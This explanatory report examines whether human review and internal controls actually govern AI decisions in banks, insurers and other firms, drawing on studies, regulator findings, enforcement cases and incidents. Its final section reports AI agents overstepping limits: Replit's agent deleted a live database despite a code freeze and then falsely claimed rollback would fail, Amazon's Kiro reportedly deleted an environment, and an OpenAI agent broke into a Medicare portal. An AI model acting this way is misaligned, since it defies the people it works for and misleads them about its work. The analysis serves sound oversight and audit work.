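Reviewers may override an AI system often without correcting its faults. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant made 12 choices in a row between two applicants for a job or loan. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

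Participants followed the generic and fair systems equally often. They tended to favour women without AI but favoured men when using the generic system. The warning and the right to disagree therefore did not protect women from that system's bias. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

Yet the participants often didn't follow the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion (the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is good) rather than automation bias.

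The experiment was online and paid participants an average of €6.00 for the hiring decisions and €4.40 for the lending decisions. They saw only six facts about each applicant, and might have learned something useful in a real interview. Still, a bank that counted overrides in this experiment would have seen plenty of independent judgement. It would have found the discrimination only by comparing men's and women's success rates. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and showing reviewers data on their own decisions.

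### Two American insurers

The best-known accusations that reviewers approve decisions without examining them concern health insurance. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong. Software at the insurer Cigna compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that the company would pay for. It passed the mismatches to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims at a time.

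Cigna called the account biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures, that the review happens after treatment and so never denies anyone care, and that the software simply matches codes and is not AI. Cigna may well be right that the software isn't AI, but a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim is still leaving the decision to the list. Its point about timing is fair as far as medical harm goes, though a patient whose claim is denied after treatment may still have to pay the bill.

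UnitedHealth allegedly pressured staff to follow an algorithm's predictions. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long older patients would need in rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In November 2023, Ross and Herman reported for STAT, a health news site, that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of its predictions. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to the average across an employee's patients, an employee who gave one patient an extra week would have to shorten other patients' stays to meet it.

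UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. It described the tool as a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and said coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Patients' families sued the same month. In February 2025 a federal judge let two of their claims go ahead and dismissed others, without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

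The lawsuit also alleges that the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time, because patients won about nine in ten of their appeals, but the win rate on appeal can't establish the overall error rate. The complaint puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%, and people with strong cases are the most likely to appeal. At those rates, appeals have exposed mistakes in 0.18% of denials. They provide very little evidence about the 99.8% that weren't appealed, so UnitedHealth can't claim that those were correct either.

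Both Cigna and naviHealth had qualified people review the software's decisions. If the reports are accurate, Cigna's doctors could overrule the software but had no time to, while naviHealth's staff may have had the time but risked missing a target if they overruled it.

### Can a review rule make things worse?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government, and argues that such policies can themselves do harm. Citing evidence that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, Green argues that the policies create false security by making a flawed system look acceptable without fixing it. Green argues that they also shift blame from the people who chose the system to the employee who approved its output.

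The same thing could happen at the bakery's bank. The risk committee has doubts about a new credit model but accepts it because an officer will check every case. The officer has 63 seconds per file and approves nearly all of them. When the bank loses money, the committee can blame the officer, whose name is on the loans. The strength of Green's argument depends on whether the committee would have rejected the model without the promise of review. If so, that promise led the bank to use a bad model; otherwise, the weak review wasted the officer's time.

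Customers can also find human involvement reassuring. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study at a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from AI alone with advice on which a banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it, especially on riskier investments. They did so because a human's involvement made the advice more appealing, not because they thought it more accurate. Customers gained because the advice was good, but the same trust would have lost them money if it had been bad.

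The field experiments count against the strongest form of Green's claim, since car parts buyers and suppliers improved on software when they had knowledge of their own. Green's remedy allows for this by requiring an institution to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. A company doesn't answer to voters, but its validators or risk committee could demand the same evidence.

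Defenders of human review propose to improve it, for example by changing what reviewers see and what their managers ask of them. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. Such encouragement is easy to give, but it could lead to worse decisions by people who already reject too much good advice, as the Joint Research Centre's participants did. Those participants asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out.

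Sampling gives reviewers more time. An officer who checks 40 random files a day instead of 400 has ten and a half minutes for each. At a 2% error rate, those 40 files contain fewer than one mistake on average, so most mistakes will go through. But over a month the officer would expect to find about 16 errors in 800 files, and would notice if the number rose to 32. Sampling is better suited to refunds, which a bank can correct later, than to irreversible medical decisions.

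Firms can also send people only the cases where the system is uncertain, which can make review worthwhile even when checking every case is not. The lending studies suggest refining this by sending loan officers the files they are likely to know more about than the system does, such as those of new businesses or firms whose revenue has suddenly changed. A bank that sends officers every complicated file may be giving them the work they do worst.

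All these proposals assume that a person can act in time, and AI agents make that harder. At Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, firms said that agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes (Bank of England, 2026). The Bank's AI Consortium, which brings together people from finance, technology and universities, discussed the question on 9 February 2026. Its members thought that keeping a human in the loop "may become increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and use them in markets as well as back offices (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

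Members debated whether such review is enough. One suggested that errors may become so numerous and varied that firms will have to monitor the parts of a system in real time, as well as its final output. Others worried that agents act too fast for staff to report problems upwards through the usual routes. These were members' personal views, not the policy of the Bank or their employers.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a suggestion to make more use of wargaming as a possible replacement for human review where review isn't practical. In wargaming, a firm simulates bad events and unexpected data to see how its systems respond. A simulation can cover thousands of cases that no officer would have time to read, but it will miss any fact that nobody thought to include. The bank would still need a way for an officer who has walked past the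 roadworks to report them.

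## Are the rules enforced, and what do audits find?

Supervisors who examine firms mostly find that the firms have rules on AI but little to stop anyone from breaking them. In the UK regulators' 2026 survey, 94% of the 105 firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, while about half reported ongoing monitoring. At least 46 or so firms therefore had a policy but reported no ongoing monitoring of whether staff and systems followed it.

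Suppose the bakery's bank doesn't allow its refund agent to pay more than £50 without a clerk's approval. The bank can enforce this limit in two ways. A preventive control blocks the forbidden action, as when the payment system rejects a refund of £51. A detective control finds it afterwards, as when a weekly report lists every refund above £50 that has no approver. If the bank has neither control, the limit holds only if everyone remembers it and the agent happens to stay below it.

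### Staff who bring their own AI

The easiest rule for employees to break is probably the one about which AI tools they may use. The loan officer with 63 seconds for each file, for example, could paste the bakery's accounts into a free chatbot, ask whether to lend and follow the answer. The chatbot would then have real authority over a £40,000 loan, although it isn't in any inventory or in the approval matrix and no validator has tested it. The bank's log would wrongly show that the officer decided alone.

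*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, including by uploading sensitive company information to public tools. About 57% had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. Two-thirds had relied on an AI answer without checking it, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI.

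Only 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so some of the rule-breakers were probably breaking older rules, such as those on confidential data. The 40% is far below the 94% in the UK survey, but that survey asked financial firms about themselves, while the 40% comes from employees in every industry. The gap may also partly reflect policies that staff have never seen.

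A Microsoft survey of British employees, published in October 2025, found that 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 51% did so every week. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it benefits from alarm about unapproved ones. Its figures on motives are more useful. About 41% of those using unapproved tools said they were used to them from their private lives, and 28% said their employer offered no approved alternative. A bank that buys an approved assistant would address the second reason but not the first.

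These admissions may understate the problem, since people who hide their use of AI from a manager may also hide it in a survey. But many violations will be trivial. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email has broken the same rule as the loan officer but has not delegated a decision. None of these figures show how often an unapproved tool made an important decision, such as a refusal or a dismissal.

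### What APRA found in Australia

The fullest recent account of enforcement inside firms comes from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it examined a group of large institutions. All were adopting AI, and some were trialling or introducing it in loan processing and claims triage. APRA (2026) described the weaknesses it found in a letter to the whole industry on 30 April.

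On unapproved tools, the regulator supported encouraging staff to experiment, but thought institutions had done little to match the experiments to the risks they were willing to take. Many relied mainly on instructing staff or detecting violations afterwards, and lacked technical restrictions. Detection comes too late to keep data confidential. If the bank learns in June that an officer uploaded the bakery's accounts in May, it can discipline the officer, but the chatbot's owner already has the accounts.

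Blocking every public chatbot can also make uploads harder for a bank to detect, because officers may photograph the file with their own phones and upload it without leaving a record in the bank's web log. Technical restrictions will therefore work better if the bank also supplies a tool good enough that few people want to get around them.

APRA also found that systems for managing identity and access had not yet adjusted to AI agents. These systems usually tie access to employment records, so when a clerk joins, changes jobs or leaves, the record changes and someone adjusts the clerk's access. An agent has no such record, and its account may keep working for years after the project ends. Many firms also ask managers to confirm each employee's access rights periodically, but an agent may have no manager assigned to it. Until a firm fixes this, the limits in its approval matrix apply to an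 agent only if someone has set them by hand.

British firms report similar problems. In September 2026 the FCA published observations from several firms on cyber security and frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. A&O Shearman notes that the publication created no new rules and that the firms saw these models exposing weaknesses in their access controls. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), firms still saw human oversight as critical, and the FCA suggested that they consider who owns decisions about using such models. These are the firms' own accounts, whereas APRA drew its conclusions from its own examination, so each source lends some support to the other.

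Most Australian institutions accepted that existing standards apply to AI, but few had put this into daily practice. APRA observed a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology", which left firms with weak controls for monitoring, changing and retiring systems after launch. The speed at which AI writes code was also straining firms' pre-release checks.

Assurance, the work of checking that controls function, had similar problems. Institutions relied on testing at a single point in time and on samples, even though AI systems can change and get worse. Few monitored their controls continuously to detect failures quickly. If the bank tests once a year, a fault that starts on a random day will go unnoticed for six months on average. If the fault makes the refund agent overpay by £1,000 a day, the bank will lose about £180,000 before the test. With weekly tests, it will lose about £3,500.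 Both figures assume that the test catches the fault, which is more likely if the people who run it understand the system.

Many internal auditors and risk staff lacked the skills or tools to assess AI, particularly agents, automated decisions and code written with AI. Boards were keen on the benefits but often didn't have the technical knowledge to challenge management, and they relied too much on suppliers' presentations. If risk staff and internal auditors can't examine the refund agent, the board hears about it only from the team that built it and the company that sold it, and both want it to stay in use.

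APRA saw little evidence that supplier contracts covered audit rights, model updates or notice of incidents, and few institutions had tested whether they could replace a critical supplier. An auditor at the bakery's bank might be unable to find out how a bought-in model changed in March because the bank's contract gives it no right to that information.

APRA now expects institutions to keep an inventory of their AI uses, assign an owner at every stage of a system's life and involve people in high-risk decisions. It also expects their risk and audit staff to be able to assess AI themselves. APRA's letter does not define a high-risk decision or what a person must do to count as involved. Institutions have to settle both themselves, so a bank could meet the expectation on paper with the officer who has 63 seconds.

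APRA also warns that where institutions fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity, it will take "stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, pursue enforcement". The letter names no institutions and uses only "many", "few" and "some" instead of counts, so readers can't tell how many institutions lacked technical restrictions. The sample is also small and consists of the largest firms. But those firms can best afford auditors and engineers, so there is little reason to expect smaller ones to have stronger controls.

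### An earlier reading from the same country

Australia's conduct regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), reviewed AI use at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms in *Beware the gap* (2024). The firms reported 624 uses of AI in operation or development in December 2023. Most firms used AI cautiously, to support staff rather than replace their decisions. But 61% planned to use more of it in the following year, and ASIC worried that governance would fall behind.

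At that stage, many firms had not written the rules. Nearly half had no policy that considered fairness to consumers or bias, and even more had none on telling consumers about AI. APRA's complaint in 2026 was mostly about how institutions applied rules they already accepted. ASIC looked at the treatment of consumers at a mixed group of licensees, while APRA looked at the resilience of the biggest institutions, so the difference in findings does not show that Australian firms spent the time between the two reviews writing policies. The two reviews do support the view that ASIC's worry was reasonable, because more than a year later, governance at large, well-funded institutions was still behind their use of AI.

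### The FCA's good and poor practice

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in firms' use of AI. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists the three subjects they cover: the treatment of consumers, including vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running).

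The criticisms resemble APRA's. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026), a trade press item based on a media alert, summarises them as weak oversight, unclear accountability, gaps in monitoring, and governance that lags behind deployment. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports a further concern about dependence on suppliers, which matches what APRA heard from boards that learned about AI from sales presentations.

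The FCA collected its examples from contact with industry, its own supervision and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI with the regulator's support. The examples probably make industry practice look better than it is, because a firm that volunteers to test its model with its regulator is likely to be more careful, or at least more confident, than one that doesn't.

Lawyers expect the FCA to follow the examples with action. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, they warn that the regulator has detected failings at more than 200 financial firms. That number may overstate how many firms broke rules, because an "area for improvement" is not necessarily a broken rule. For example, a bank that monitors its chatbot monthly when weekly would be better could have such a failing without breaking any law.

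In the LawFuel article, Latham & Watkins also expects more scrutiny and advises firms to be ready to show evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. For decision rights, a firm would have to produce its approval matrix and show that last year's decisions followed it.

### How an auditor tests a decision right

An auditor can check whether the rules are enforced by tracing decisions back to the authority behind them. At the bakery's bank, the auditor would first get the current and past approval matrices, then a complete list of last year's refunds. The list should come from the payment system and match the total in the accounts. A list from the agent's team could leave out payments that the agent failed to log, which are the ones the auditor most wants to see.

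Traditionally, the auditor next chooses a sample of refunds. For each one, the auditor finds who or what approved it and when, what limit applied that day, and whether the approver had the right to approve it then. Dates matter because a clerk who could approve £500 in April may have moved to another department by June. An approval given an hour after the payment is also a breach, even if it came from the right person.

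Small random samples often miss rare breaches. Suppose the agent paid 120,000 refunds in a year, and 310 of them were over £50 and lacked approval. An auditor who checks 60 refunds at random has an 86% chance of missing all 310. Finding no breaches in a sample of that size is consistent with a breach rate as high as 4.9%, or about 5,800 refunds.

Software records make most of this sampling unnecessary, because the auditor can run a query that compares all 120,000 refunds with the matrix and lists every breach. If 280 of the 310 breaches fell on one weekend, someone probably raised the agent's limit to clear a backlog. The auditor would then try to find out who raised it and check whether the matrix allowed them to. The other 30 would need separate explanations, and may be more serious if nobody can supply one.

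A clean query shows only that nothing forbidden happened last year. It can't show whether the bank's controls prevented it or whether the agent never tried. The auditor therefore attempts some forbidden actions in a copy of the system with no real money:

| What the auditor attempts | Result if the control works | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Have the agent pay £51 without approval | The payment system refuses and logs the attempt | The limit exists only in the matrix or the agent's instructions |
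| Have it pay one customer £49 three times in a week | The third claim goes to staff | Nobody built the cumulative limit |
| Approve £200 as a clerk, then change the amount to £400 | The approval lapses | The approval covers the conversation, not the payment |
| Raise the agent's limit using one engineer's login | The system asks for a second person | Separation of duties doesn't cover settings |
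| Withdraw the agent's access at midnight | No further payment leaves | The stop procedure needs someone who is asleep |

Tests on the copy show little about the live system unless both have the same settings. The settings can easily become different, for example when an engineer raises a limit in the live system during an emergency and forgets to update the copy. The auditor can compare the settings, or arrange one harmless attempt in the live system, such as a refund of £51 to an account the bank owns.

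Auditors often test an automated control only once because they assume that software that blocks a £51 payment today will block it tomorrow unless someone changes it. That is true of the payment system, but not of anything that depends on the language model's judgement, such as whether the agent sorts a complaint into the right row of the matrix. Auditors have to repeat those tests many times, as a bank's validators do. The skills gap that APRA described matters partly because auditors trained on ordinary software may not think to repeat a test that has already passed.

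The clerk's review is the hardest part to audit. If the log shows that a clerk approved 90 refunds in three minutes, the clerk can't have read the complaints, but at 40 seconds per refund the auditor can't tell from the log. The auditor could ask the clerk to explain a few past approvals with the file open, or plant errors in the queue to see whether the clerk catches them. An audit that skips this step tests only whether the clerk has formal authority to decide, so a bank may pass even if its staff approve everything.

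### What regulators have punished

The best-documented penalties are based on older duties to supervise staff, lend fairly and avoid harming consumers. These duties don't depend on whether a firm broke its own AI policy, but in several cases the regulator found that the people who were supposed to decide were not the ones who could.

The clearest example is the hedge fund Two Sigma, whose models choose trades. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, found that employees had identified weaknesses in some models by March 2019 but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. Staff could, without approval, change settings that affected live models. One employee did so for more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties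 and repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts it had harmed, without admitting or denying the findings.

The employee changed the models' decisions by altering their settings, without having to overrule them. An auditor who checked only whether the models or the portfolio managers had approved each trade would have found nothing wrong. Trying to change a setting from an ordinary researcher's login would have exposed the weakness in minutes. Some employees already knew about the weakness, so an audit would have confirmed a problem that the firm had failed to act on for more than four years.

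In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student lender, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its lending models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged them. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained models on staff's past discretionary decisions and had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest settled without admitting the allegations, and must maintain written policies and test its models for fair lending.

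The immigration rule shows why a firm's inventory should include fixed rules as well as sophisticated models. The rule refused people outright, but it could fall outside the current American definition of a model because it involves no statistics. According to the state, the model learned from discretionary human decisions that nobody had checked, yet banks hope that human discretion will correct a model's mistakes.

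Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had fed it poor-quality images, barely trained staff and failed to monitor how often it was wrong. The system produced thousands of false matches, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Employees followed customers, searched them or called the police, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended years earlier. The settlement banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

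When Rite Aid's system sent an alert, an employee formally had the right to decide whether to approach the customer. But an employee who doesn't know how often the alerts are wrong has no reason to doubt one, and may get into trouble for ignoring it. The FTC faulted Rite Aid largely for failing to provide what employees would have needed to have real authority over that decision.

European cases have come closer to testing whether human review is genuine. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's decisions to cut off drivers over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found their involvement not much more than a purely symbolic act, because Uber had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge and they had not spoken to the drivers. It therefore treated the decisions as automated under EU law. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection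 authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. The company had automatically refused credit card applications from people with good credit, then failed to explain the refusals properly when the applicants asked.

A competent auditor could have found most of these failings with simple tests:

| Case | Central failing | A test that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Two Sigma | Staff could change live models without approval | Try to change a setting from a researcher's login |
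| Earnest Operations | No tests for unfair effects | Compare approval rates for similar applicants in different groups |
| Rite Aid | No check on false matches | Count the wrong alerts in a few stores for a month |
| Uber | Symbolic human review | Ask a reviewer to explain one driver's case |
| Hamburg lender | No adequate reasons for refusals | Ask for the reasons behind one refusal |

These tests require little knowledge of machine learning, which partly answers worries about auditors' skills. An auditor who can't assess a neural network can still ask for the reasons behind one refusal. The second and third tests require data that a firm may not have. Many lenders don't record applicants' ethnicity, and a store has to find out who the people in its alerts really were.

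Enforcement was slow. The FTC acted three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system, and the SEC acted nearly six years after Two Sigma's employees had noticed the weakness. The payments also varied widely. A lender that saved $500,000 a year by not testing its models could cover a payment the size of Earnest's with five years of savings, even if it were certain to get caught. That comparison leaves out legal costs, repairs and bad publicity, which may worry a lender more than the fine. Two Sigma's $255 million is much harder to treat as a routine business expense, but most of it was money owed to clients, and a firm whose errors were harder to measure would have less to repay.

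These cases are also a poor guide to how common such failings are. Regulators choose cases they expect to win, in areas where someone has complained or reported a problem. A firm whose clerks approve everything is unlikely to appear in an enforcement notice if there is no visible harm.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City tried a more direct approach with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before its use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it will use the tool. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly. The tool's output must either be the only factor, count for more than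 any other factor, or overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such tool or concluded that their recruiters had the final say. The paper coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

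The city's enforcement did little to clear it up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of those may turn out not to be violations, but a difference that large suggests that the department's checks were not thorough. The auditors found that the department's staff lacked the technical expertise to assess the tools and had not consulted the city's own technology office.

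The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about such tools. Few rejected applicants know that software scored them, so most don't know they have a reason to complain. Those who did know would have struggled to report it, because 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

Suppose the bakery's bank used its tool to score 6,000 job applications in New York. If the tool automatically rejected 5,700 people, the bank would need a bias audit. If a recruiter had to approve each rejection, the bank could argue that a person made the decision and that the law didn't apply, even if the recruiter spent only 25 seconds on each. Whether that argument holds depends on how much weight recruiters give the score. An inspector could test this by comparing the scores with the recruiters' decisions, but would first have to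 visit the bank, which would have published nothing.

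## What went wrong in known incidents?

In most well-documented incidents, software did something that its permissions allowed but nobody at the firm wanted. The best sources on these incidents are official findings and companies' own statements. Companies usually admit what happened, but they often dispute how much AI contributed.

### Older cases

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. In 2013, the SEC traced the loss to an update of Knight's order-routing software. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and orders that reached that server activated a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old function kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders, so the system made about 4 million trades from 212 orders.

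Knight's managers had formal authority to stop the software but no written procedure for doing so. No rule required a second technician to check the update. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it, and the positions passed $6 billion. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the fault, but staff didn't treat them as warnings. While looking for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

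Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of confusion, almost as much as the $12 million penalty the SEC later imposed. The SEC also made Knight hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Within a year of the losses, the company had merged with the trading firm Getco.

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business that bought and resold houses, using an algorithm to forecast their prices. In November 2021 it wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, then chief executive, said that house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company expected. Press reports citing insiders said that Zillow had stopped its pricing staff from adjusting the algorithm's figures because it wanted to buy houses faster. If so, an employee who thought an offer was too high could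 not stop it. Staff adjustments might not have saved the business, however, since the car parts buyers who overruled their company's tool mostly lowered its profits.

Air Canada's rules required passengers to apply for a bereavement discount before they travelled, but the chatbot on its website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada refused him the discount, pointing out that another page of the website stated the correct rule and arguing that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had not authorised the chatbot to change fare rules, but a customer could not have known that.

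### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs code. Lemkin said the agent deleted the app's database despite instructions not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. SFist (2025) reports that the agent's instructions included a line to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

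Lemkin therefore held the right to approve every change, and the instructions were very clear. But they existed only as text in a conversation. The agent could still alter the production database, the live one holding real data, and no other software checked whether Lemkin had approved the change.

The agent then wrongly reported that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, could not bring the data back. Lemkin's later post, reproduced by LatestLY, acknowledged that the rollback did work. Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the recovery. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, quotes an interview-based article that credits Replit and says that this was "not a catastrophic software failure". Either way, the lasting harm was mostly lost time and trust. A customer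 who had believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding a database that could have been restored.

The agent's messages, which news reports emphasized, described it as having "panicked" and made a "catastrophic failure of judgment", but they are weak evidence of the cause. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct, and this agent had also been wrong about the rollback. A firm investigating such an incident should start with the database log.

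Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. Replit also began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without risking live code. An agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, even if the agent fails to follow an instruction to freeze changes.

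### Deloitte's invented references

Deloitte Australia's failure was in a written report and involved no agent or live system. The Australian government's employment department paid the firm about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited academic works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

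A corrected version, published in October 2025, disclosed that the team had used a generative AI tool, which the original had not mentioned. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations stood. Deloitte did not publicly blame the tool for the errors, so the tool's role in them is an inference, although language models are well known to invent references.

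The AI had no formal authority here. Deloitte's staff were responsible for what they delivered, and the department decided whether to accept it. Both had a chance to catch the invented references, and neither did. Looking up 140 references at two minutes each takes less than five hours. But a reviewer who reads for argument and style will usually assume that a reference exists, because human authors seldom invent one. A rule that staff must review AI drafts, like the one at PwC Singapore, would have applied to this report, but to prevent the error it would also have had to require someone to open the sources.

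### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and GeekWire sets out both accounts. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. The newspaper, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. It reported that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

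According to employees cited in a repost of the newspaper's text, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Changes like these would normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the disruption extremely limited and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

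The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because in both an engineer had too much access and the tool could use it. Amazon is right that a person with that access could also have deleted the environment, but an engineer would probably hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a fault in it. Shariff argues that firms lose this kind of judgement when they use agents. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a suitable remedy under either explanation.

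The newspaper reported a second AI-related incident. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in a week. In one, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months. That reference was deleted before the meeting to discuss it.

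Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said in the same statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the bad advice. It seems to mean that the real fault was in its own systems, which let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. Even by Amazon's account, the engineer had the formal authority to make the change, and the AI tool had at least some of the real authority.

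Accounts also differ on whether Amazon then changed its approval rules. Fortune (2026) cites a report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Fortune also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" in a note about changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Friction could mean automated checks or slower releases, so Treadwell may have promised tighter controls without adding a sign-off rule.

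The value of a sign-off rule would depend on how much time reviewers have to check each change. If ten junior engineers each send one senior engineer six AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper check takes 20 minutes, the senior engineer has 20 hours of reviewing a day. Amazon's engineers may have had little time to spare. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, another repost of the newspaper's text, cites several engineers who said job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day.

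### OpenAI's agents

AI developers use agents for their own research and coding, so like any other employer, they have to decide what those agents may do. They also sometimes run models internally without the safeguards that customers get.

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then got into the Medicare portal, which is run by another body, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Services Australia had the right to decide whether outsiders could open the non-public files, so OpenAI could not have given the agent permission.

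The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, saying much the same. The political consequences were larger. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and gained a new argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

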